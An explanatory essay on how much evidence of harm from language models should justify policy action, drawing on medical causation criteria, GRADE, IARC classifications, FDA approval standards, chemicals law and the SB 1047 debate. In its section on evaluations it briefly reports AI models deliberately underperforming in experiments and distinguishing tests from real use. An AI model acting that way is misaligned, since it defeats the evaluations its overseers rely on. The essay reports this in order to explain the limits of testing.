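# How much evidence of harm from language models is enough for policy action

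## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text and, increasingly, to carry out tasks. Governments have to decide whether to restrict these systems while research on their effects is still thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Models change quickly, and evidence about their effects on people and societies takes time to collect and assess. If a government acts early, its measures may be ineffective or harmful, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave people exposed to harm in the meantime.

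The report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the governments present asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The UK government commissioned it, according to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, and the UK AI Security Institute houses its secretariat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers, and over 100 experts contributed. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. An official of the US Department of Commerce sat on the panel for the first edition, in January 2025, but the 2026 panel has no American member. The writers had full discretion over the content, and they recommend no policy. They chose to focus on risks from frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, because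 the dilemma is most severe where risks are least understood. The report therefore surveys hard cases, and its many evidence gaps are not typical of what is known about AI in general.

Bengio (2025), the first *International AI Safety Report*, warned that early measures might turn out "ineffective or unnecessary". The 2026 edition changed this to "ineffective or even harmful". The 2025 edition had the stronger warning about delay, that mitigation could become impossible after a sudden leap in capabilities. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of scientists, was published in July 2026 and also warns that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. These warnings don't establish how much evidence is enough. According to Bengio (2025), researchers broadly agreed that progress would help on several questions, including which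 thresholds for triggering protective measures are sensible.

### Collingridge's older version of the problem

David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at Aston University, described a similar dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, when people can still control it, they know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

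*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that a technology's harmful effect can be avoided only if somebody knows that the technology has or will have that effect, and the technology can still be changed. Often one or both conditions are missing. In Collingridge's example, changing the design or use of the motor car would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today the effects are plain, but change is hard because other technologies have grown up around the car and would have to change too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, also describes a political obstacle, which is that groups with an interest in keeping a technology gather around it and resist control.

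The two dilemmas overlap but are not identical. Collingridge worries that society will lose its power to change the technology if it delays. Bengio and colleagues worry mainly about the harm people suffer during the delay, which can be serious even when the technology remains easy to change. Some language models are easier to change than others. A company can alter or withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers. But the developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues point out that no recall is possible after such a release, so the problem of controlling those copies goes beyond cost and delay.

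Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it at little expense. Genus and Stirling observe that later writers cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with such remedies. Croy did engage with them, and objected that correctability costs money. To decide how much to spend on it, a government must predict how bad its mistakes are likely to be, which Collingridge had said it could not do. Croy answered that governments are not limited to ignorance or hindsight. For most technologies, reliable prediction is possible to some degree, and the practical task is to find out to what degree. For language models, that depends on what sort of evidence is available.

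### What each kind of evidence can show

Suppose people consult a chatbot about their symptoms. The example is realistic, since one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The suspected harm is that the chatbot reassures some people who need urgent care, so they stay at home.

A randomised trial would test this by assigning people at random to consult either the chatbot or an ordinary search engine, then counting how many in each group fail to seek care they need. Because the groups differ only by chance at the start, a difference too large for chance to explain points to the chatbot as the cause. No other method isolates cause as well. But the result applies only to the people, period and chatbot version in the trial, and the trial can miss small effects. Suppose that 3.0% of people with urgent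 symptoms stay at home after using a search engine and 3.4% after using the chatbot. With 500 people in each group, researchers would expect 15 cases against 17, a gap that chance often produces. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 30,000 people with urgent symptoms in each group. So if a trial finds no effect, the chatbot may be harmless or the trial may have been too small. Researchers also cannot ethically expose people to serious danger knowingly, so a real trial would probably use written scenarios and record what participants say they would do.

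In an observational study, researchers collect data without assigning people to groups. They might compare the hospital records of people who used the chatbot with the records of people who did not. Such a study can cover millions of users under ordinary conditions, over years, and can detect outcomes too rare for a trial. However, it is poor at establishing cause. People who ask a chatbot about chest pain may be people who have no doctor, and they might have stayed at home even without the chatbot. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age or income, but an unrecorded difference can make the chatbot appear harmful when it isn't, or hide a real harm.

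An evaluation is a structured test of the model itself, usually before or soon after release. Testers could put a thousand written cases to the chatbot and have doctors grade the replies. The test is quick, and testers can repeat it on every new version, but it measures the model's output, not what users do with it. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's test results and its behaviour in real use. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Models have also deliberately underperformed in experiments, and they are increasingly able to distinguish a test from real use. A related method is red-teaming, in which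 a team searches for a system's weaknesses. Finding none does not show that the risk is low, since a team with little time or access often misses faults. A bad evaluation result is therefore generally stronger evidence than a good one, but it still does not show harm, because users may ignore bad advice.

Incident reports are another kind of evidence. Suppose a man describes chest pain to a chatbot, reads that it is probably indigestion, and has a heart attack that night. His family or hospital reports the case. One such report can establish within days that a danger deserves attention, and it may show how the failure happened. It cannot show how often such harm occurs, because nobody files a report when the advice was good and many bad outcomes go unreported. It also leaves open whether the chatbot made a difference, since the man might have stayed at home without it. In 2025 Bengio noted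 that reports of harm from AI-generated fake content were common but reliable statistics on its frequency were lacking. A year later Bengio and colleagues found that systematic data on such misuse were still limited.

Forecasts use expert judgment or models to estimate what has not happened yet, such as how many people will rely on the chatbot instead of a doctor in two years' time, and how many of them will come to harm. For systems that do not exist yet, the only evidence available is forecasts and laboratory findings on present systems. Nobody can check a forecast against outcomes until later, and it depends on every assumption that went into it. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, distinguish risk, where someone can estimate how likely an event is and how bad it would be, from uncertainty, where at least one of those estimates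 is unreliable. A forecast made under uncertainty can still be expressed as an exact percentage, which is easy to mistake for a measurement.

The mix of evidence varies by harm. Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, while the case for risks from future capabilities rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The evidence a regulator receives also depends on who submits it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on US federal AI policy, distinguishes "issue advocates", whose evidence narrows the options towards a policy they favour, from "honest brokers", whose evidence widens the options.

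### Thresholds, errors and the burden of proof

In the symptom example, 3.4% of people with urgent symptoms stay at home after consulting the chatbot, but 3.0% would have stayed at home after using a search engine instead. The difference, 0.4 percentage points or 40 people in every 10,000, is the chatbot's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Marginal risk depends on what the chatbot is compared with. It might be much higher compared with a telephone line staffed by nurses, while for people who would otherwise have consulted nobody, the chatbot might reduce the risk. People who agree on every fact about the chatbot can therefore disagree about its marginal risk because they are comparing it with different alternatives.

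Now suppose a health ministry is considering a rule that the chatbot must refuse questions about symptoms. The evidence threshold is the strength of evidence of harm that the ministry requires before it adopts the rule. It could insist on two large randomised trials, or settle for a poor evaluation and a cluster of incident reports. Each policy has its own threshold, so one harm can have several. The ministry might need much weaker evidence to require a line of text with the emergency number than to impose a ban.

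Wherever the ministry sets the threshold, it can make two kinds of error. If it imposes the refusal rule when the chatbot is no worse than a search engine, that is a false alarm, and people lose useful advice. If it leaves the chatbot alone when the added danger is real, that is a missed harm. With the same evidence, lowering the threshold produces more false alarms and fewer missed harms, and raising it does the opposite, so the ministry can reduce both only with better evidence.

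The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and it matters most when there is hardly any. If nobody has run a trial of the chatbot, it stays on the market when the ministry has to show harm, but stays off when the developer has to show safety. Bengio describes similar arrangements in AI risk frameworks. Some trigger protective measures when new evidence of risk appears, and others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. Developers know which safety problems arose during development and how their models did in internal tests, but they do not disclose much of this, so people who have to show harm may be unable to get the data.

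### Whether a harm is real, how large it is, and whether a rule would reduce it

People arguing about language models often treat these three questions as one, although an answer to one may leave the others open. The symptom chatbot does real harm if it leads even a few people to stay at home when they would otherwise have sought care. The size of the harm also depends on how many people use it. If the chatbot caused 40 extra people in every 10,000 users with urgent symptoms to miss care they need, a million such users a year would mean 4,000 extra people missing care, and ten thousand would mean 40.

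Neither figure shows that the refusal rule would help. If users went back to the search engine, the extra cases would disappear, but if they turned to another chatbot with worse advice and 5% of them stayed at home, the rule would add to the existing harm. A trial comparing the chatbot with a search engine could not show which would happen. That would take a study of the rule, such as one in which some users meet the refusal and others do not. Conversely, an easy measure like the emergency number may be worth adopting while the size of the harm is still unknown.

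Actual disputes have the same gaps. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé point out that we may know advanced AI can help with certain cyber tasks but be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe cyberattacks will become. There is even less evidence about the rules themselves. Dozens of AI governance instruments are in use around the world, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that they rarely measure their real-world effectiveness. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on the long-term effects of leading developers' voluntary safety measures.

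### Four positions

Four positions on what governments should do recur in the debate:

- Wait for studies: a government should restrict language models only after research has shown harm to a set standard, an approach known as evidence-gated policy.
- Act before proof: under the precautionary principle, a family of rules for dealing with serious harm, lack of proof is no sufficient reason to postpone protection.
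- Make rules that produce evidence: governments should first require such things as testing and incident reporting, in line with the preference in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) for mechanisms that generate evidence frequently.
- Agree in advance what evidence triggers action: governments or developers should make if-then commitments, promises to take a stated measure if a stated finding about a model emerges.

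## How medicine and chemical regulation decide that evidence is sufficient

In medicine and chemical regulation, how much evidence is enough depends on the decision being made. Slight evidence of harm may justify keeping a drug from pregnant women, but the company that wants to sell the drug normally needs a controlled trial to show that it works.

### Hill's nine viewpoints on causation

Austin Bradford Hill, a British medical statistician, had studied smoking and lung cancer with the epidemiologist Richard Doll. In *The Environment and Disease*, Hill (1965) asked when doctors may conclude that an observed association is causal. He assumed that chance had already been ruled out, and he treated cause as a practical matter of whether changing the suspected cause would change how often the harm occurs. He proposed nine viewpoints from which to examine the association.

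1. Strength: heavy smokers died of lung cancer at twenty to thirty times the rate of non-smokers. Any rival explanation would need some feature of life so closely tied to smoking that researchers should easily find it.
2. Consistency: different people find the association in different places and by different methods. A US government committee had found the link between smoking and lung cancer in 29 studies that looked back from patients and 7 that followed people forward.
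3. Specificity: the harm is limited to particular people and diseases. At a nickel refinery in South Wales, the excess of lung and nasal cancer fell wholly on workers in the chemical processes.
4. Temporality: the cause comes before the effect. A diet may lead to a disease, or the early disease may change what people eat.
5. Biological gradient: more exposure brings more harm, as when lung cancer deaths rise with the number of cigarettes smoked daily.
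6. Plausibility: a known biological mechanism could explain the effect. Hill thought this helpful but would not demand it, because it depends on the knowledge of the day.
7. Coherence: the causal explanation does not seriously conflict with known facts about the disease.
8. Experiment: somebody removes the suspected cause and the harm declines. Hill thought the strongest support might come from here.
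9. Analogy: something similar already has a known effect. After thalidomide, which caused birth defects, Hill would have accepted slighter evidence against another drug taken in pregnancy.

Hill rejected the idea that his viewpoints for judging causation were rules. He held that none of them gives indisputable evidence and none is required. In his example of a nickel refinery, 16 of about a thousand workers and pensioners died of lung cancer in ten years, when national rates predicted one death. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, and Hill knew of no similar study, but he doubted that anyone would hesitate to accept the figures as proof of a grave hazard.

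Under Hill's first viewpoint, strength of association, harm from a widely used product can be large in total and still very hard to establish without a randomised trial. Hill judged causation by the ratio between two rates and used the absolute difference to count the extra deaths. In the symptom chatbot example, the ratio of 3.4% to 3.0% is only 1.13, so in an observational study almost any unrecorded difference between the two groups could explain it, even though the extra cases could number in the thousands each year. Hill warned against dismissing a causal explanation merely because the association is slight. He also complained that researchers too often conclude "no difference" from "no significant difference".

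Hill ended by discussing when evidence justifies action. He thought scientists should judge causation without regard to the consequences of that judgment, but he accepted that in practice people require stronger evidence for some measures than for others. Relatively slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, since little harm would follow if the suspicion were wrong. Fair evidence might justify replacing a probably carcinogenic oil in a workplace. Only very strong evidence would justify making people burn a fuel in their homes that they dislike, or give up cigarettes, fats and sugar. Even then, he did not think every critic had to be satisfied before anyone acted. He said that all scientific work is incomplete, but that this gives nobody "a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have".

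His list is still used. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* cites it beside newer and more formal theories of causation. The list has no standard scale for the strength of evidence, so two panels that rate evidence "fair" may mean different things.

### GRADE: rating the evidence, then deciding

Health panels commonly use a system called GRADE for this, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. A panel first defines the people concerned, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes that matter to patients. It then rates the whole body of evidence for each outcome separately. Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE Handbook*, define four levels:

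- High: the panel is very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate.
- Moderate: the true effect is probably close to the estimate, but may be substantially different.
- Low: the true effect may be substantially different.
- Very low: the true effect is likely to be substantially different.

The starting level depends on the type of study. According to *GRADEing outcomes step-by-step*, the help page for the system's software, GRADEpro, randomised trials start at high, and observational studies start at low unless the panel uses ROBINS-I, a detailed tool for finding bias in observational studies.

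Five problems can then lower the rating by one or two levels each: flaws in how researchers ran the studies (risk of bias), unexplained disagreement between results (inconsistency), evidence about people, treatments or outcomes that differ somewhat from those in question (indirectness), too few participants or events (imprecision), and signs that unwelcome results stayed unpublished (publication bias). Three features can raise it: a large effect, a gradient between dose and response, or plausible distortions that would all have made the effect look smaller than it is. The first two correspond to Hill's strength and gradient.

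Suppose researchers assign 400 people at random to use a symptom chatbot or a search engine. Everyone reads a written case of an urgent illness and says what they would do. In the chatbot group 20 of 200 people would stay at home, and in the search group 12 of 200. By the time the trial appears, the developer has replaced the model. A panel might rate the trial like this:

| Possible problem | In the invented trial | Change to the rating |
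|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Sound random assignment, and nobody dropped out | None |
| Inconsistency | No other trial to compare it with | None |
| Indirectness | An older model, and stated intentions instead of real visits to a doctor | Down one or two levels |
| Imprecision | Only 32 people in total chose to stay at home | Down one level |
| Publication bias | No sign of unpublished trials | None |

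The rating of the evidence drops from high to low or very low. The estimated harm is 4 extra people in every 100, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, runs from 1 fewer to 9 more. The true harm could be well above the estimate as easily as below it, so a low rating does not mean that the chatbot is safe.

A panel that uses evidence about an older model to judge a newer one must decide how far to lower the evidence's rating. Schünemann and colleagues give examples from medicine. Trials of a cholesterol drug taken in the morning remain good evidence about taking it at night, so their rating stays the same. Trials of antiviral drugs against seasonal flu lose two levels as evidence about avian flu, because the viruses may respond differently. The panel would need to know which of these cases the new model resembles. If testers gave the same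 written cases to both models and got nearly the same replies, the panel would have a fair argument for a small reduction. Without such a comparison, or information from the developer about what changed, it could only guess how much to lower the rating.

Under GRADE, whether an estimate is precise enough also depends on the decision. In one of the handbook's examples, a drug prevents 1.3 strokes per 100 patients, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.0. If the drug is cheap and harmless, a panel might recommend it for any benefit above 0.5, and the whole interval is above that threshold. If the drug is toxic, the panel might require a benefit of at least 1, and the same data would be too imprecise because the interval extends below 1. The same reasoning applies to the chatbot trial. If researchers repeated it with 4,000 people and found the same percentages, the interval would run from 2.3 to 5.7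 extra people per 100. That would be precise enough for a ministry that would require an emergency number for any harm above 1 in 100, but not for one that would order the chatbot to refuse symptom questions only if the harm were above 3 in 100.

The recommendation is a separate step. According to *Core GRADE 7*, a 2025 article on the current version of GRADE, panels make a strong recommendation when the good consequences clearly outweigh the bad, and a conditional one when the balance is less clear. Good evidence can therefore lead to a conditional recommendation. Schünemann and colleagues describe a lung cancer treatment that trials have shown to add a few months of life, but that causes side effects some patients would not accept. Panels also sometimes make strong recommendations on weak evidence, though GRADE discourages it. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low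 or very low confidence*, guidance for people who write medical guidelines, lists five exceptions, including a treatment that may save lives in a life-threatening situation. In all five, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong.

Reviewers still have to use judgment, and two careful reviewers may rate the same trial differently. Schünemann and colleagues value the system because it makes reviewers state their reasons, so that others can dispute them.

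### Why the cancer agency rates hazard and not risk

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, answers a narrower question. A hazard, in the terms of IARC (2019), is something capable of causing cancer, while a risk is the probability that cancer will occur at a given level of exposure. IARC's expert groups rate only how strong the evidence of a hazard is:

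- Group 1, carcinogenic to humans: usually because studies in people have established a causal link and ruled out chance, bias and confounding (a third factor that explains the link) with reasonable confidence.
- Group 2A, probably carcinogenic: generally on at least two of three findings, namely limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong evidence that the agent works in the way carcinogens do. At least one finding must involve exposed people or human cells or tissues.
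- Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic: generally on only one of the three.
- Group 3, not classifiable: most other cases.

In June 2024, 29 experts from 13 countries met to evaluate talc and acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics and fibres (IARC, 2024). They put acrylonitrile in Group 1 (carcinogenic to humans) because of studies of lung cancer in people. They put talc in Group 2A (probably carcinogenic to humans) because the evidence of ovarian cancer in people was limited, but animal studies and laboratory work on human cells supported it.

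The groups are easy to misread because agents with equally strong evidence against them can pose very different dangers. *Misleading nomenclature in the IARC Monographs Programme*, which proposes clearer labels, lists tobacco smoke, plutonium and solar radiation among the agents in Group 1, although the danger from ordinary exposure to each is very different. IARC accepts this drawback because a small risk can matter if exposure is widespread, and because in many populations nobody knows how much exposure there is. It recommends no policy and leaves governments to work out the risk and decide what to do.

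IARC's Group 3 classification often means that research has serious gaps, and it is not a finding of safety. To conclude that human studies suggest an agent does not cause cancer, IARC's experts need several high-quality studies that agree and cover the full range of exposures people encounter. Few products would have such studies soon after their release. Even with them, the conclusion applies only to the cancers, people and length of observation in those studies.

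### Three standards for drugs in the United States

Hill and IARC were concerned with evidence of harm, whereas drug law mostly requires a maker to show that a drug works and is safe enough before selling it. Requiring less evidence therefore lets a drug on to the market sooner, but requiring less evidence to restrict a chatbot would take it off the market sooner.

For full approval, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. The law defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect under the conditions of use in its labelling. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, explains that the drug's benefits must also outweigh its risks under those conditions, and that a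 riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit.

The FDA historically relied on two trials to approve a drug, although since 1997 the law has allowed one trial with confirmatory evidence, such as animal studies or data on related drugs. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced on the agency's behalf that one trial would become the default. They acknowledged that a second trial reduces the risk of approving a drug because of a chance result. A drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of a falsely favourable result in one trial, or 250 in 10,000. The chance of this happening in two independent trials is 2.5% of 2.5%, or about 6 in 10,000. But they argued that scientists now know much more about how drugs work, and that a poor comparison group or a badly chosen outcome can produce misleading results in four trials as well as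 in one.

Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017, before the policy changed, the most common number of studies behind a new approval was already one, and considered this a reason for concern about the strength of the evidence. Prasad and Makary still allow the FDA to ask for more trials if a drug's mechanism is vague or nonspecific, or if the trial measured a short-term or substitute outcome. Most studies of a chatbot's effects on people would fall under that exception.

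Accelerated approval has a lower threshold. For serious conditions, the FDA can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The maker must usually run further trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if those trials fail. The leukaemia drug imatinib won approval in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts, and Prasad and Makary point out that national cancer data later showed a dramatic fall in deaths. The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth, but later trials did not show that patients lived longer. The agency revoked that approval in 2011, after patients had received the drug for more than three years.

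Full approval can also rest on a substitute measure if the FDA accepts that the measure reliably predicts benefit. A JAMA study found that most adult cancer drug approvals over two decades were full approvals of wider uses based on such measures, according to *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

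Emergency use authorisation requires the least evidence. Once the government has declared that an emergency justifies it, the FDA may authorise a product if it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available. The FDA considers controlled trials if they exist, but the law does not require them. The authorisation is temporary, and the FDA can revoke it quickly. In March 2020 the agency authorised hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients with COVID-19, and revoked the authorisation in June after new evidence suggested that the drug was unlikely to work. Both of the lower standards therefore depend on someone continuing to collect evidence after release and being able to reverse the decision.

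### Who must supply the data on chemicals

Chemicals law in the United States and the European Union shows that an evidence threshold has little effect if nobody has to produce the evidence.

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let roughly 62,000 chemicals already in commerce stay there without new tests. To order tests, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) generally had to find first that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that it was produced in large quantities with substantial exposure. For a little-studied chemical, the first finding required some of the evidence that the tests were meant to supply. Restricting a chemical was harder still, and even the strongest evidence of a hazard could be insufficient. In 1989 the EPA banned most uses of asbestos, which IARC had already placed in Group 1, its category for the strongest evidence. Two years later a federal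 appeals court overturned most of the ban, partly because the EPA had not shown that the ban was the least burdensome adequate measure.

Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. The EPA can now order tests more easily, must reach a finding on each new chemical before it enters the market, and no longer has to prove that a restriction is the least burdensome option. In 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported into the United States. But companies still don't have to supply a standard set of safety tests with every new chemical, and the EPA must establish that an existing chemical poses an unreasonable risk before restricting it.

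The EU's main chemicals regulation, REACH, in force since 2007, is based on the principle "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, and the requirements grow with the tonnage. Companies also had to register older chemicals, in stages. They may not sell a chemical if the data are missing, whereas under the original US act they could keep selling a chemical with no data indefinitely.

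To restrict a registered substance across the EU, however, the authorities normally have to show that it poses an unacceptable risk, so the burden of proof returns to them. It moves back to companies for certain substances of very high concern, which a company may keep using only if it shows that it controls the risk adequately or, failing that, that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. REACH also relies on companies to assess their own products, which creates a conflict of interest. IARC deals with such conflicts by letting the experts who have them share what they know at its meetings but excluding them from the evaluation.

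### What carries over to language models

Policymakers dealing with language models could easily adopt the practice of matching the amount of evidence they require to the measure they are considering. A ministry could also publish its rating of the evidence separately from its decision, so that people who dislike the decision can say whether they dispute the rating or the decision itself. Experience with chemical regulation is also relevant because developers hold much of the evidence about their models, as chemical companies did about their products.

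Drug approval fits language models less well. The FDA judges a fixed substance for a stated use at a stated dose. A language model may answer a question about chest pain, draft a contract and write software, and no single balance of benefit and risk covers all three. An IARC-style hazard rating of a whole model would also provide little information, because almost any general-purpose tool can cause some harm. Asking whether a model can cause harm is useful only for a particular use and group of people, such as medical advice to people with urgent symptoms. A drug trial follows the patients who take the drug, but language models can also harm people who have never used them, such as victims of fraud written with a chatbot. In these respects, language models are more like chemicals, which also have many uses and reach people who never chose them.

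A new drug molecule needs its own approval, but a developer can change a chatbot overnight and keep the same name. If regulators insisted on direct trials of the current version, their evidence would nearly always be out of date. IARC has a partial answer to a similar problem. Even when the human evidence is inadequate, it can place an agent in Group 2A if there is strong evidence that the agent belongs to a class whose members it has already classified as carcinogenic or probably carcinogenic. Regulators could likewise treat a harm found in several models as presumptive evidence about the next one, particularly if different teams had found it by different methods, as Hill's second viewpoint recommends. But chemists can often explain why two molecules should behave alike, and it is much less certain that related language models will. In the experiment described earlier, training models to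 sound warmer was enough to make them noticeably less accurate. Regulators who relied on similarity between models would need to keep testing whether it held.

Expert opinion matters in AI policy, but GRADE does not count it as a category of evidence. Schünemann and colleagues treat it as an interpretation of studies, and say a panel should examine the studies themselves. That is a sensible rule for the symptom chatbot. But there may be no studies of people to examine for harms from models that do not exist yet, in which case a panel that followed GRADE strictly would have nothing to rate.

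## The case for waiting for studies before restricting AI

If there are no studies to rate, a government can restrict the technology as a precaution or wait for evidence. Supporters of evidence-gated policy would wait. The best-known of them accept laws against demonstrated harms, and several want companies to disclose more, but they object to restrictions that anticipate harms nobody has yet observed.

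### The dispute over SB 1047

This position became prominent in 2024 because of SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down models they directly controlled (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

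Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, objected to the bill in a letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She supported rules against "demonstrable risks to public safety" and thought there was ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. But she saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties or help people create weapons. She also doubted that the bill could work, because it relied on standards and evaluations that did not exist yet, and urged the legislature to put it aside for further study. A week later, she and seven other California Democrats in Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, a rare move into state politics according to GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

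When Newsom vetoed the bill in September, he wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted but "must be based on empirical evidence and science" (Newsom, 2024). He also agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. Much of his complaint was about scope. The bill selected models by size and cost, so it would have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions and missed smaller models that might be just as dangerous. This objection supports a different rule, possibly a broader one. He asked the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others for a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks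 and report serious incidents.

In a California State Senate press release, Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that his bill lacked empirical evidence. The two sides also disagreed about how much the bill would burden developers. In a letter supporting it, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum" and pointed out that it created no licensing regime. Lofgren expected it to stop developers from releasing open models. Under Hill's reasoning about morning sickness drugs, slight evidence would be enough for a measure that imposes little burden, so people who agreed on the evidence could still disagree about the bill.

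### A high standard for "highly committal" policy

Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers stated the position more generally in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard", and warned that significant legislation without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. But they also expected significantly riskier models in the near future, and wanted an early warning system as soon as possible, with laboratory tests before release and reports of misuse afterwards.

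The principle is sensible and matches medical practice, where measures that would be harder to justify if wrong need more evidence. But Bommasani and colleagues did not say which policies are highly committal or what standard of evidence is high enough. A ban on open models would surely count as highly committal, while it is much less clear that a duty to write a safety plan would. Both sides in the SB 1047 dispute could therefore have endorsed the principle.

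Their programme has a similar weakness. It consists of a list of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a list of possible policies, and a blueprint that matches policies to conditions. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that nobody could tell when these milestones had been reached. A large public catalogue of AI risks already existed when Bommasani and colleagues asked for one. Casper and colleagues also criticised undisclosed industry ties within Bommasani's group. Many members of that group wrote a 2025 article in *Science* that gave more attention to policies that produce evidence.

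### Two meanings of marginal risk

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was a particularly forceful opponent of SB 1047, according to Fortune (2024). In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argues that decades of law already cover computer systems, and that governments should depart from that law only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". He considers past alarms a reason for doubt. Many people called GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, too dangerous to release, but companies have since run far more powerful models for years with, in his view, minimal effects on security threats. He also saw no meaningful example of deepfakes skewing the 2024 US presidential election.

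Casado attributes the marginal-risk approach to leading academics, but he defines the term differently. Bommasani and colleagues use it in the usual sense of risk added beyond existing tools. Casado uses it to mean "a new class of risk" that requires a fundamental change in policy. If language models doubled the number of people who lose their savings to fraud, the marginal risk would be enormous under the first definition, but there might be none under Casado's, since fraud is an old crime that existing laws forbid. His definition also requires deciding whether new policy is needed before measuring marginal risk, although the measurement was supposed to inform that decision.

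Even on the first definition, developers can measure only part of the marginal risk before release. They could run a randomised trial in which volunteers plan a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, some with the unreleased model and the internet and others with the internet alone. That would show how much the model helps those people with that task, but the number of extra attacks also depends on how many people would try, what obstacles they would meet after planning, and whether defenders would benefit from the same model. As Casper and colleagues point out, any forecast of future marginal risk is partly speculative.

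The comparison also needs a fixed starting point. If each of ten successive models makes fraud 5% more common, fraud ends up 63% more common overall, but a regulator who compared each model only with its predecessor would see only small increases.

For many harms, a government that insists on measuring a model's marginal risk before restricting it must wait until people are using the model. It can still intervene then if the model is a hosted chatbot, but with an open-weight model it may get good evidence only when nobody can recall the copies. Lofgren cited a US federal agency's advice to monitor open models and not restrict them for now. That advice is reasonable only if a useful response would still be possible once monitoring found a problem.

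### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject probabilities of disaster

Other advocates of early action rely on forecasts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think these are worthless for policy when the event is unprecedented. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability: "The whole idea of estimating the probability of AGI risk is not meaningful".

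*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 newsletter essay, considers three ways to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction. The first is to use the record of similar events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI. The second is to derive the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they know the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. The third is personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more. The median among forecasters with strong records was 0.38%.

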